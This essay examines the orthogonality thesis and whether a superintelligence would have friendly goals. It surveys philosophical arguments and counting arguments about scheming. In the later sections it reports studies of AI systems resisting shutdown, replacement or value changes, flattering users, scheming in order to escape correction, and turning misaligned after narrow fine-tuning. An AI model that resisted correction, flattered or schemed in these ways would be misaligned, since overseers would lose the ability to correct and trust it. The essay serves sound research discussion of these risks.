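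An AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that no bachelor is married. Nobody discovers such truths by observation, so Bentham's Bulldog argues that a mind able to reach them could reach moral truths too. A reader commenting on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replies that human morality may depend on starting points, such as the value of sentient life, that another mind need not share. Euclid's postulates likewise seemed to be the only possible ones until mathematicians found other geometries that were just as consistent. An AI would also notice errors in its calculus when its rockets missed, but it may never run into anything that corrects its moral errors.

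The blogger's best example is Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays. The blogger argues that if the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference, and that a fully rational paperclip maximiser would likewise see that paperclips aren't worth maximising. Bostrom replies that the man could still be a brilliant planner. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) challenges this with an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagines such a person and calls her Hortense. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to arrange in advance to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. It is odd for a brilliant planner to have to work against herself like this, so the example weakens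 Bostrom's reply.

It helps the moral realist less, though. Hortense is incoherent because what she wants on Monday conflicts with what she will want on Tuesday, whereas a paperclip maximiser always has the same goal. Street also imagines someone who still feels pain on Tuesdays but is calm about it, and Petersen agrees that this person could be indifferent to future Tuesdays without incoherence. Without the conflict, the preference is merely strange, and the realist still has to show that strangeness alone can make a preference irrational.

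Suppose the AI does discover that killing people is wrong. Dung grants internalism in its strongest form, but replies that it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how clever minds behave. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, people who understand moral theory, and might even teach it, but feel no pull to act on it. Psychopaths may be real examples. A strong internalist accepts that such people exist but denies that they are sincere when they call an act wrong. So if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung remarks that "this is not comforting". A realist could answer that the machine must lack some moral knowledge, and so is not superintelligent in that domain, but it would still be able to build the paperclip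 factories.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may not meet that condition. Even on the strong view, a moral judgement guarantees only some motivation, so someone who judges that she ought to give her savings to famine relief may be moved to give only fifty pounds. Bentham's Bulldog expects rational reflection to supply the rest of the motivation, as it has helped people overcome instincts such as disgust. But people who reason their way past disgust usually start from an existing concern for fairness or for the person who disgusts them, whereas the maximiser would care only about paperclips.

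### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Any AI able to outwit humanity would understand that the people who asked for paperclips did not want to be made into them, so it seems strange that it would do this anyway. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes, points out that the standard story relies on a large assumption, that the machine masters human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. He acknowledges that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

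A man who swindles widows is good at it because he understands what they want. An AI could similarly understand human wishes perfectly and give them no weight when it chooses what to do. Telling it to do what we really mean would not help unless it already cared about what we mean. Its builders would have to make it care while it was still too simple to understand the instruction, so they couldn't use the finished superintelligence's help to work out how.

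The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that understanding ethics and caring about it are hard to separate. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common root, so it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. Dung replies that a superintelligence could be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, without being motivated to act on its conclusions. This reply addresses moral knowledge, but Railton is talking about responsiveness, which is closer to caring. If Railton is right, a superintelligence would probably acquire some moral sensitivity, though he doesn't claim that every possible one must.

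### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument switches from general intelligence, by which they mean something like human intelligence but more of it, to instrumental intelligence. An argument that changes the sense of a word halfway is invalid even if every premise is true. For example, feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, but it doesn't follow that feathers cannot be dark. Müller and Cannon therefore try using the same sense of "intelligence" throughout.

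| Sense of "intelligence" | A superintelligence would escape control | Any intelligence can go with any goal | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, then instrumental | True | True | The conclusion does not follow |
| General in both | True | False | One premise is false |
| Instrumental in both | Doubtful | True | The first premise holds only if the sense widens until it is general |

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both places, they say, orthogonality is no longer credible. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and drop it, so a mind far more intelligent than ours should be able to do so too. Anyone who disagrees must hold that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, would not bother to, would never revise them, or would not act on the revised goals, even though humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and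 act accordingly.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, the claim about control becomes harder to support. AlphaZero has superhuman instrumental intelligence and threatens nobody. A dangerous game-playing program would have to think beyond the game and notice, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A dangerous AI would have to think like the general. If it can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances at Go, they ask, why could it not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go?

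Häggström answers that a superintelligence could certainly consider the thought that something matters more than winning, but might reject it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins", the claim about winning is false too. If it means "leads to fewer violations of the Ten Commandments", the AI can accept the claim and not care. Müller and Cannon's conclusion requires a moral truth that motivates every mind able to understand it, so their argument again depends on the four premises.

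Müller and Cannon's example of the general doesn't help them much either. She gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war. She revises a means, and nothing in the story leads her to ask whether the war is worth winning. Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to suppose that an AI's insights would stop short of its final goals, but it isn't arbitrary, because choosing means is different from choosing ends.

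Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on, but then they ought to state this openly and justify it. Or they could say that a superintelligence might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon think this claim would need its own defence and would make orthogonality unnecessary. The six-step argument is compatible with this, since it requires only that an unfriendly superintelligence be possible. Müller and Cannon also concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, so their objection offers limited reassurance even if it succeeds.

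### Why an AI might keep the goal it has

Dung agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals, but he argues that its current goals would usually give it no reason to change them. He gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason to keep that goal, because he might join the other side if it changed. This is goal-content integrity, which Bostrom supports by arguing that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later.

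Häggström's example is a paperclip maximiser that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for deciding is the number of paperclips, so it compares how many it can expect if it keeps its goal with how many it can expect if it switches. Suppose, with invented figures, that it would make a billion paperclips if it kept its goal, but only five million if it switched, because it would then close its factories to protect the rivers. It keeps its goal because that produces more paperclips. Switching would be better for ecosystems, but the maximiser would judge by that standard only after it had switched.

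Under the same rule, an AI can also have reason to change its goal. In a second story of Häggström's, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the maximiser and reads its source code. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the same goal, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the captor keeps its promise gives an expected 10¹¹ paperclips, which is better than a billion, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this may not work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer and disputed theory developed partly in the hope of making agents immune to blackmail.

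Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström use such cases to distinguish two versions of orthogonality in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). The strong version holds that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in any environment. The weak version holds only that each combination is possible in some environment. A clever paperclip maximiser would not keep its goal for long near the ecosystem AI, which counts against the strong version but not the weak one.

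Bostrom lists four exceptions to goal-content integrity, the tendency of an agent to protect its final goals from change. If others can inspect an agent's goals and will trade only with agents that value keeping their word, the agent may adopt that value to get the trade. It may also change its goals because others care what they are. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. And if part of its goal takes up a lot of memory but covers a situation that will almost never arise, the agent may delete that part. People change their goals more freely. Somebody who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. None of the four exceptions involves recognising moral truth, and an AI would want to become compassionate only if it had somehow acquired that wish.

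Southan, Ward and Semler challenge the principle in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. But they argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to its goals, because it no longer has that goal, so rationality does not forbid the change. This seems right about a goal that simply lapses. However, an AI that has to edit its own code still has the old goal when it decides whether to make the edit, and the edit is a bad way to achieve it. Even if rationality permits an AI to abandon the goal of making paperclips, that doesn't give it a reason to adopt moral goals instead. One of the three adds, in an online discussion of the paper, that an agent which believes an act is wrong might have a moral reason not to change its goals in a way that would lead it to commit that act. Moral truth might therefore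 help a good AI to keep its goals, even if it could not reform a bad one.

### Systems without one fixed goal

These arguments are most convincing for a machine whose goal is a single formula. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not realise that preserving ecosystems is worthier and switch goals. Häggström replied that such a machine's goal would have been something like "paperclips until I find something worthier" all along, not simply paperclips. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of the required kind are possible. His reply shows how a perfect maximiser would behave, but not that real systems would be like one.

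Dung tries to do so using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Designers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. Dung infers that the reward determines the system's final goal and that skill is independent of that goal. But a reward can shape a system without becoming its goal, much as evolution shaped people through reproduction, yet people use contraception. Dung leaves open whether every kind of reward could produce competence across a wide range of real tasks, and whether his reasoning extends to systems trained in other ways.

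He also has to explain why people revise their final goals if superintelligences would not. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to believe, because hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. His other suggestion, that humans and AIs may differ in this respect, is easier to defend but predicts less.

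Training might leave an AI with vague wishes to be helpful, to be honest and to make money for its owner. These goals conflict, and no formula says how much each one counts. When the AI asks whether to change, its present goals may give no clear answer, so reflection could well alter the balance. Müller and Cannon's picture fits such a system better than Häggström's. But the AI's goals could get better or worse, and it might drop honesty. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles somewhere. If orthogonality is true, it could settle almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is true, it could settle only at objective morality. An intermediate possibility is that there are a limited number of resting places, and designers would then have to start the AI near a good one. So the less definite an AI's goals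 are, the less we can predict about them from Dung's argument, but a critic needs a further argument to show that they would improve.

### An AI that has to work out its own goals

Petersen's argument starts from the fact that nobody can write out a complicated goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether clips count if nobody can use them because all the paper and people have been turned into clips. If only useful paperclips count, the maximiser is much less threatening. Bostrom agrees that an AI would have to learn any goal as complex as human values. But learning a final goal seems impossible. If the AI corrects its goal by some standard, that standard was already its real goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary.

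Petersen's solution is coherence, a standard definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to value companionship over money, he seems to have learned something about what he really wants. An AI could similarly adjust its beliefs and provisional goals until they fit together.

Coherence alone would not make an AI good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. Petersen therefore adds that a program can copy itself, split or merge, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. Petersen argues that the same is true of the AI and its designers. The AI carries on their goals, so it must work out why they wanted paperclips to understand its own goal. The designers in turn carry on other people's goals, and there is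 no sharp line between them either. Petersen concludes that an AI that follows these connections will end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, and thinks that doing so simply is ethical reasoning.

The weak step in Petersen's argument is the one from descendants to designers. An AI has an instrumental reason to make its successors share its goals, but this gives it no reason to serve its predecessors. A woman whose parents had her so that someone would take over the farm can fully understand their purpose and still become a musician. Petersen can reply that she already has wants of her own, whereas his AI is still unsure what it wants and has its designers' intentions as evidence. This reply works if the AI treats those intentions as the standard its goal must meet. Designers might build it to do so, but then its good conduct would come from their design rather than from its intelligence.

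Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument depends on six principles, five that he attributes to Bostrom and one of his own. Someone who gave each principle about an 82% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would also arrive at 30%. He also allows for an exception. If someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, the AI would have nothing to work out, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

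### A moral AI might not be friendly

Even a superintelligence that found the moral truth and obeyed it would be friendly only if the moral truth favours human beings. It might judge that people are unfit to govern themselves because they keep starting wars, and take control permanently without killing anyone. It might also conclude that humans should not survive. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggested that designers who could still choose the AI's values could compromise by leaving the Milky Way to humans and animals and having the AI maximise pleasure in the other hundred billion galaxies.

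Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it and say it might not harm anybody. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing us were objectively good, we should be killed, and Dung says we probably ought not to resist. That may settle whether anyone could rightly complain, but a superintelligence that kills everyone because doing so is right has still exterminated humanity.

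There is some experimental evidence of tension between virtue and human control. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models to follow one of three written sets of principles. The "virtuous" set, based on Aristotle's ethics, encouraged honesty, justice, the pursuit of excellence, autonomy and a sense of dignity. The "subordinate" set drew on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and encouraged obedience and acceptance of an assigned role. The third was a general mix of helpful and harmless principles. For each set, a model criticised and rewrote answers to fit the principles, and the researchers then trained on the rewritten answers.

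They asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements on subjects such as gaining power or escaping human oversight. At every level of training, the virtuous models gave risky answers most often and the subordinate models least often. Further training on virtuous answers raised a generic model's share of risky answers, and further training on subordinate answers lowered it. Since a model's answers may not match its conduct, they also tested how larger models behaved. In 50 scenarios, somebody with apparent authority pressed the model over several turns to give up something, such as its access to computing power. In 240 others, the model learned from office emails of a plan to replace it or to require approval for its actions. The virtuous models resisted more in both sets of scenarios.

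These results are weaker evidence about extinction than the title suggests. In the email test, models counted as acting against the decision if they argued or asked for reconsideration, not only if they resorted to blackmail, even though a good employee might well question a decision. The models' virtuous principles also included valuing their own autonomy, so the training should have produced some resistance, and another conception of virtue might produce less. Del Pinal and colleagues use "existential risk" to mean dispositions that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, not a plan to harm anyone. They write that a virtuous superintelligence might let people flourish, but that whether it did "would not be entirely up to us".

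On requests for help with harmful activities such as weapons, cybercrime and harassment, however, the subordinate models were less safe than the virtuous ones, which reliably refused. If the pattern holds for much more capable systems, an AI built to obey would be easier to switch off, but also more willing to make a biological weapon for whoever controlled it.

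## How likely it is that a very intelligent AI would have unfriendly goals

Even if unfriendly superintelligences are possible, they could be extremely rare, so step 3 of the argument, that the system's goals are unfriendly, needs separate support. To judge how likely step 3 is, we need to know how an AI gets its goals.

It also matters how far those goals would be from the ones people intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that some degree of misalignment in AI agents would not be surprising, but that an argument that they will disempower humanity needs much more severe misalignment. Misalignment can range from a chatbot that flatters its users to one that wants everybody dead. Evidence of small faults supports step 3 only if such faults would become deadly in a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they would, but many of their critics do not.

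### Counting the possible goals

The simplest argument for step 3 is that people need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and few of the goals an AI might have would require it to preserve all of these. MIRI concludes that "most possible goals an ASI could exhibit would be very bad for us" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). On this view, not knowing what a superintelligence would want is no reason to think a good outcome is as likely as a bad one. *IABIED Book Review* (2026), an assessment of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a lottery, where you can be confident that your number won't win even if you have no idea which number will.

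A lottery machine picks every number with equal probability, though, and AI companies are trying hard to pick a good goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, notes that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, yet factories turn out cars all day. Suppose there is one friendly goal and N unfriendly ones, and that training makes the friendly goal k times as likely as any particular unfriendly one. Then:

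P(friendly) = k / (k + N)

If N is a million and training favours no goal over the others (k = 1), the chance of a friendly AI is about one in a million. If k is also a million, the chance is one half, and if k is a billion, it is 99.9%. These figures are invented, but they show that we can infer very little from the number of unfriendly goals until we know how strongly training favours the friendly one.

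Carlsmith therefore counts only the goals that would let an AI do well in training. He is interested in schemers, AIs that pretend to share their trainers' goals in order to gain power later. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it can expect to get more of whatever it wants by behaving well until nobody can correct it. More kinds of schemer than of non-schemer would therefore do well in training. In what Carlsmith calls the strict version of the argument, this means training will probably produce a schemer. He finds a "hazy" version more persuasive, in which there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

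### Why the same counting seems to rule out learning

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that an argument of the same form would prove that AI cannot learn anything. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. A network generalises if it also does well on new examples, and overfits if it has only memorised the training examples.

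Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways of assigning an answer to every pair. Training on 992 correct sums rules out all but 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 of these, and nearly all of those that remain give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. Networks trained on this problem do generalise to new sums, although anyone who treated the remaining possibilities as equally likely would expect them to fail.

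Bad networks can be built. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on unseen examples. These networks got almost everything right in training but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. With ordinary training, the same kind of network scored 98.5%, even though many bad solutions were close by.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possibility the same probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how you divide up the possibilities, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. If you draw a random straight line across the circle from edge to edge, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?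 The answer is 1/3 if you choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. The answers differ because "a random line" is vague, and "a random goal" is at least as vague.

A commenter on that post objects that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of possible goals under almost any reasonable way of dividing them up. The post's author replies that this is just another counting argument, and compares it to a case from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs. Yet natural selection produced legs fairly easily because they are useful. Training may produce friendliness in the same way, but nobody knows how hard it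 is to set up a selection process that reliably does so.

### Answers to Belrose and Pope

Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction above 10%, has argued that counting works if you count settings of the parameters, since training chooses parameters and many different settings can produce the same behaviour. In a network with 1,000 bits of memory, for example, the rule for addition might take up 100 bits. The other 900 can hold anything without affecting the answers, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ ways to store the rule. If memorising the training examples takes 600 bits, only 400 are left for everything else, including whatever the network does with new sums. That gives 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to memorise, so there are 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many ways to store the rule. Because simple solutions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, counting settings predicts that networks will generalise.

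Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies the same correction to goals in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. A goal such as helpfulness takes some memory to specify. A program that leaves its goal to chance takes less, and could end up with a goal about aardvarks or abacuses. Even if training settled on the simplest possible goal, that goal would presumably be bizarre, like making everything black. Byrnes agrees that scheming takes extra computation, because a schemer has to track both the truth and its cover story, and that this is some evidence against scheming. But any AI that could take over the world must already be good at planning and deceiving, so he thinks we should assume those abilities when we ask what goals it would have.

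This reply assumes that an AI has something like a separate part that holds its goal, and that training could put any goal there. Belrose and Pope argue that a network instead learns habits suited to different situations, and that a "goal" is just our way of summarising those habits. A network with a separate, replaceable goal would have to store a lot of knowledge that its current goal didn't need, so they think training should favour something more specialised. They imagine a hospital system that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that another program rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. Even if this system were powerful enough to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all operations, they expect it would instead find plans that fool the rating program, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating.

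That is convincing about the hospital system, but habits don't fully explain what people do. A woman who is saving up to visit her sister abroad will find another airline if hers goes bankrupt, and a boat if there are no flights. Her goal explains what she does in situations that are new to her. To carry out a long campaign against humanity, a superintelligence would need to be at least as persistent as her. If no AI is ever that persistent, step 3 is doubtful, but AI companies will also have failed to build the capable agents they are working on.

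Belrose and Pope also borrow a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about whether a frog is trying to catch flies or small black dots. In a pond where nearly all the black dots are flies, it makes no difference. They think training similarly only has to produce the right behaviour in situations an AI is likely to meet. But a superintelligence could create situations that nobody had tested, and then it might matter a great deal which goal it had learned.

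*IABIED Book Review* describes a real example of this from a video game called CoinRun. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed it. However, another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that the researchers could fix the problem by placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training levels. So training can give an AI the wrong goal when two goals fit the data equally well, but a few well-chosen examples can be enough to separate them. The researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, though. Distinguishing an AI that would never seize power from one that is waiting for a good opportunity is harder, because the test would have to look like a good opportunity to an AI cleverer than the people testing it.

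Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems much too confident. Refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that it won't happen, and their other evidence is rather general. For example, they say that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. Their figure also leaves out AIs that have bad goals and don't hide them. But they are right that a counting argument alone can't show that an unfriendly superintelligence is nearly certain, and Carlsmith's hazy version of the argument is easier to defend because it claims less.

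### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on an argument about how training works. They say in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book, that AI systems are grown rather than crafted. No engineer writes down a network's goals. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the network's measured behaviour, and the engineers don't know what is going on inside the network.

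Natural selection works in a similarly blind way, and its results often have little to do with what it selected for. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and breed. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts because it wanted descendants, but it would have to understand how winter, hunger and mating are connected. Evolution could much more easily produce a squirrel with an urge to hide nuts. The urge is crude (some studies find that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they bury), but it was good enough to help them survive the winter.

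Human tastes have the same kind of origin. Our ancestors did better if they liked sugar and fat, which supplied scarce energy. Their descendants invented ice cream, and then sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories. They also invented contraception. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) summarises Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that even if you knew natural selection had produced a mind, you would have found it very hard to predict what it would want in new circumstances. So we can't predict what an AI will want once it is far more powerful than it was in training.

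They think this has already started to happen. Companies want chatbots to help people, but it is easier to measure whether people say they were helped. The two usually match, but when they don't, chatbots have often favored flattery, even with users who were losing touch with reality. The book takes the idea further with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to delight its customers. When Mink becomes powerful enough to get exactly what it wants, it pursues strings of gibberish, which replace delighted customers roughly as sucralose replaces ripe berries, and it no longer has any use for the customers themselves.

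*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that, other things being equal, an AI is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently pursuing it earns reward. Suppose the people who rate an AI's reports always prefer a confident tone, even when the report is wrong. Sounding confident will then earn reward more reliably than being right, and the AI may learn to care about it more. The paper also says that an AI could learn several goals at once, some good and some bad, and that these could conflict in unfamiliar situations, as people's motives do.

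All this makes it quite likely that a superintelligence would want something its makers did not intend, but it is much weaker evidence that the superintelligence would want something terrible. Judged by reproduction, which is what evolution selects for, people have done rather well so far. There are eight billion of them, and most still want children, though birth rates in many rich countries have fallen too low to keep the population steady. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that what people want has only begun to diverge from what evolution selected for, because our technology is still primitive compared with what a superintelligence would have.

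### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training an AI resembles breeding dogs more than natural selection, because developers, like breeders, have goals and evolution doesn't. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, and developers likewise choose what a model reads and what earns it a reward. Breeders have produced many kinds of dog that hardly ever attack people unprovoked. According to the post, this is not wholly reassuring, since a superintelligent dog might decide to replace us with better owners.

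Evolution also changes minds much less directly than gradient descent does. It can only alter genes, which hold far less information than a brain does, and everything an animal learns dies with it. Gradient descent adjusts the network's connections themselves. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that this gives trainers much finer control, and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer metaphors where they need evidence. *IABIED Book Review* still finds the comparison with evolution useful for a common method of training chatbots. Developers first train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that model rates highly. The first model is rather like the genes, which fix what an animal finds rewarding before it starts to learn.

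Pope adds in *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that evolution could hardly have made early humans care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model has read a great deal about human values, so its trainers don't have to create the idea of kindness, only connect it to what the model does. That may be difficult too, since a model can understand kindness without caring about it. But one of the main reasons squirrels ended up with an urge instead of a plan is that they lacked the relevant concept, and that reason doesn't apply to a language model.

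What a model learns from human writing also affects how it goes wrong. Collier (2025) notes in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky and Soares' example of an alien mind is Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Sydney tried to break up a journalist's marriage and became jealous when it failed, which is not very alien behavior. Developers have since learned to suppress such outbursts fairly well, though Collier agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the same techniques may not work on much more capable systems. She also notes that Yudkowsky was already predicting strange AI values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand rather than grow it. If he expected the same result from the opposite method, the argument can't depend on AI being grown as much as the book suggests.

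These differences make the comparison with ice cream a poor basis for near certainty that a very intelligent AI would have unfriendly goals. Even if AI did inherit human values, that would be only partly reassuring, since many people have used power to kill.

### Whether cleverer people behave better

If intelligence tended to improve conduct, we might expect more intelligent people to behave better, and there is some sign that they do. *Is the association between general cognitive ability and violent crime caused by family-level confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) compared the intelligence scores of 700,514 Swedish men at about age 18 with their criminal records. Men with higher scores were less likely to have a conviction for violence, with a regression coefficient of −0.19. Between full brothers, who share a home and many of their genes, the coefficient shrank to −0.10,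 so family background seems to account for nearly half of the link. The link is modest, and it may be overstated, because convictions count only the offenders who were caught and more intelligent offenders may be caught less often.

Other researchers have studied cooperation using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) pooled experiments in which students at different American universities played the game repeatedly. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT entrance test.

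In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted players into more and less intelligent groups and found that the more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run. The effect was strong in games where betrayal brings a quick gain and a larger loss later. The more intelligent players seem to have been better at seeing that cooperation would benefit them. That benefit is a good reason to cooperate with someone you will meet again and who can retaliate, but a superintelligence might not need to worry about future encounters or retaliation.

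Scott Aaronson's example is about moral insight rather than self-interest. According to Dung, Aaronson observed that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis, and that most leading researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. Dung accepts that their intelligence seems to have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism.

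I think the example is weaker than it looks. Many of the scientists who left were Jewish or had Jewish families, and the regime was driving them out of their jobs. They didn't need exceptional insight to see that the regime was bad for them. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. The leaders of the regime weren't stupid either. At the Nuremberg trials, the prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the defendants an IQ test with an average score of 100. Hermann Göring scored 138, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had ruled the occupied Netherlands, scored 141.

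Even a strong link between intelligence and good behaviour in people might not carry over to AI. People of differing intelligence have much the same emotions, grow up in the same sorts of families and depend on others in the same ways. More intelligent people also tend to earn more, so they have less need to steal and more to lose by going to prison. An AI wouldn't gain any of this just by being intelligent. A language model may pick up some of it from human writing, but its good behaviour would then depend on the text its developers used and how they trained it. The studies also cover only the small range of ability found among humans, and it would be rash to extend the trend far outside it.

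### What AI systems have done so far

Present AI models are not superintelligent, but researchers can use them to test whether ability and good conduct go together. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall moments in 824 works of science fiction and popular science when a robot or AI had to make an important decision. The model turned these into 9,056 questions, each with a range of good and bad answers. People then voted on the answers to 51 of them, and the researchers compared a model's choices with the votes. One question is whether a model in the position of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser should turn everybody into paperclips.

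The model's judgements matched human judgements 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% when it was given a written list of ethical rules, called a constitution. The fictional machines had made the approved choice in only 21.2% of cases. Someone who doubts orthogonality might welcome this as a sign that real AI has become clever and is much nicer than the AI in films.

Another result from the same study supports the opposite view. When the researchers added a hostile instruction to the prompt, the match without a constitution fell from 79.4% to 23.3%, about as low as for the fictional machines. With a constitution, it was 92.3% despite the hostile instruction. The model was equally intelligent each time, so intelligence alone didn't make it behave well. Its developers had also presumably trained it to be harmless. And choosing the nice answer in a questionnaire doesn't show that a model would act on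 it, since a scheming model would choose the same answer.

Training can change a model's behavior just as sharply. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant asked for code supplies code with security holes, without telling the user. Afterwards the model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, such as by saying that AI should enslave humans or giving people dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about what sort of character it was, as well as how to write bad code.

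This result is worrying because developers could accidentally spoil a model's values while teaching it something quite narrow. It also counts against the idea that an AI has one arbitrary, self-contained goal. How well the model behaves in one area seems to be linked to how well it behaves in others, so good training might spread too. This is consistent with Del Pinal and colleagues' finding that models became more or less willing to accept human control depending on which virtues they had learned.

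In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent values by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether the choices fitted a single ranking. More capable models were more consistent, and the largest showed circular preferences of the kind Taylor describes less than 1% of the time. But the values weren't always good. Some models valued lives in some countries more than in others, and more capable models were more opposed to having their values changed. If this trend continues, a superintelligence will have definite preferences, and we may not like them. However, these were answers to forced choices in a questionnaire, and people's answers to such questions don't tell you much about how they live.

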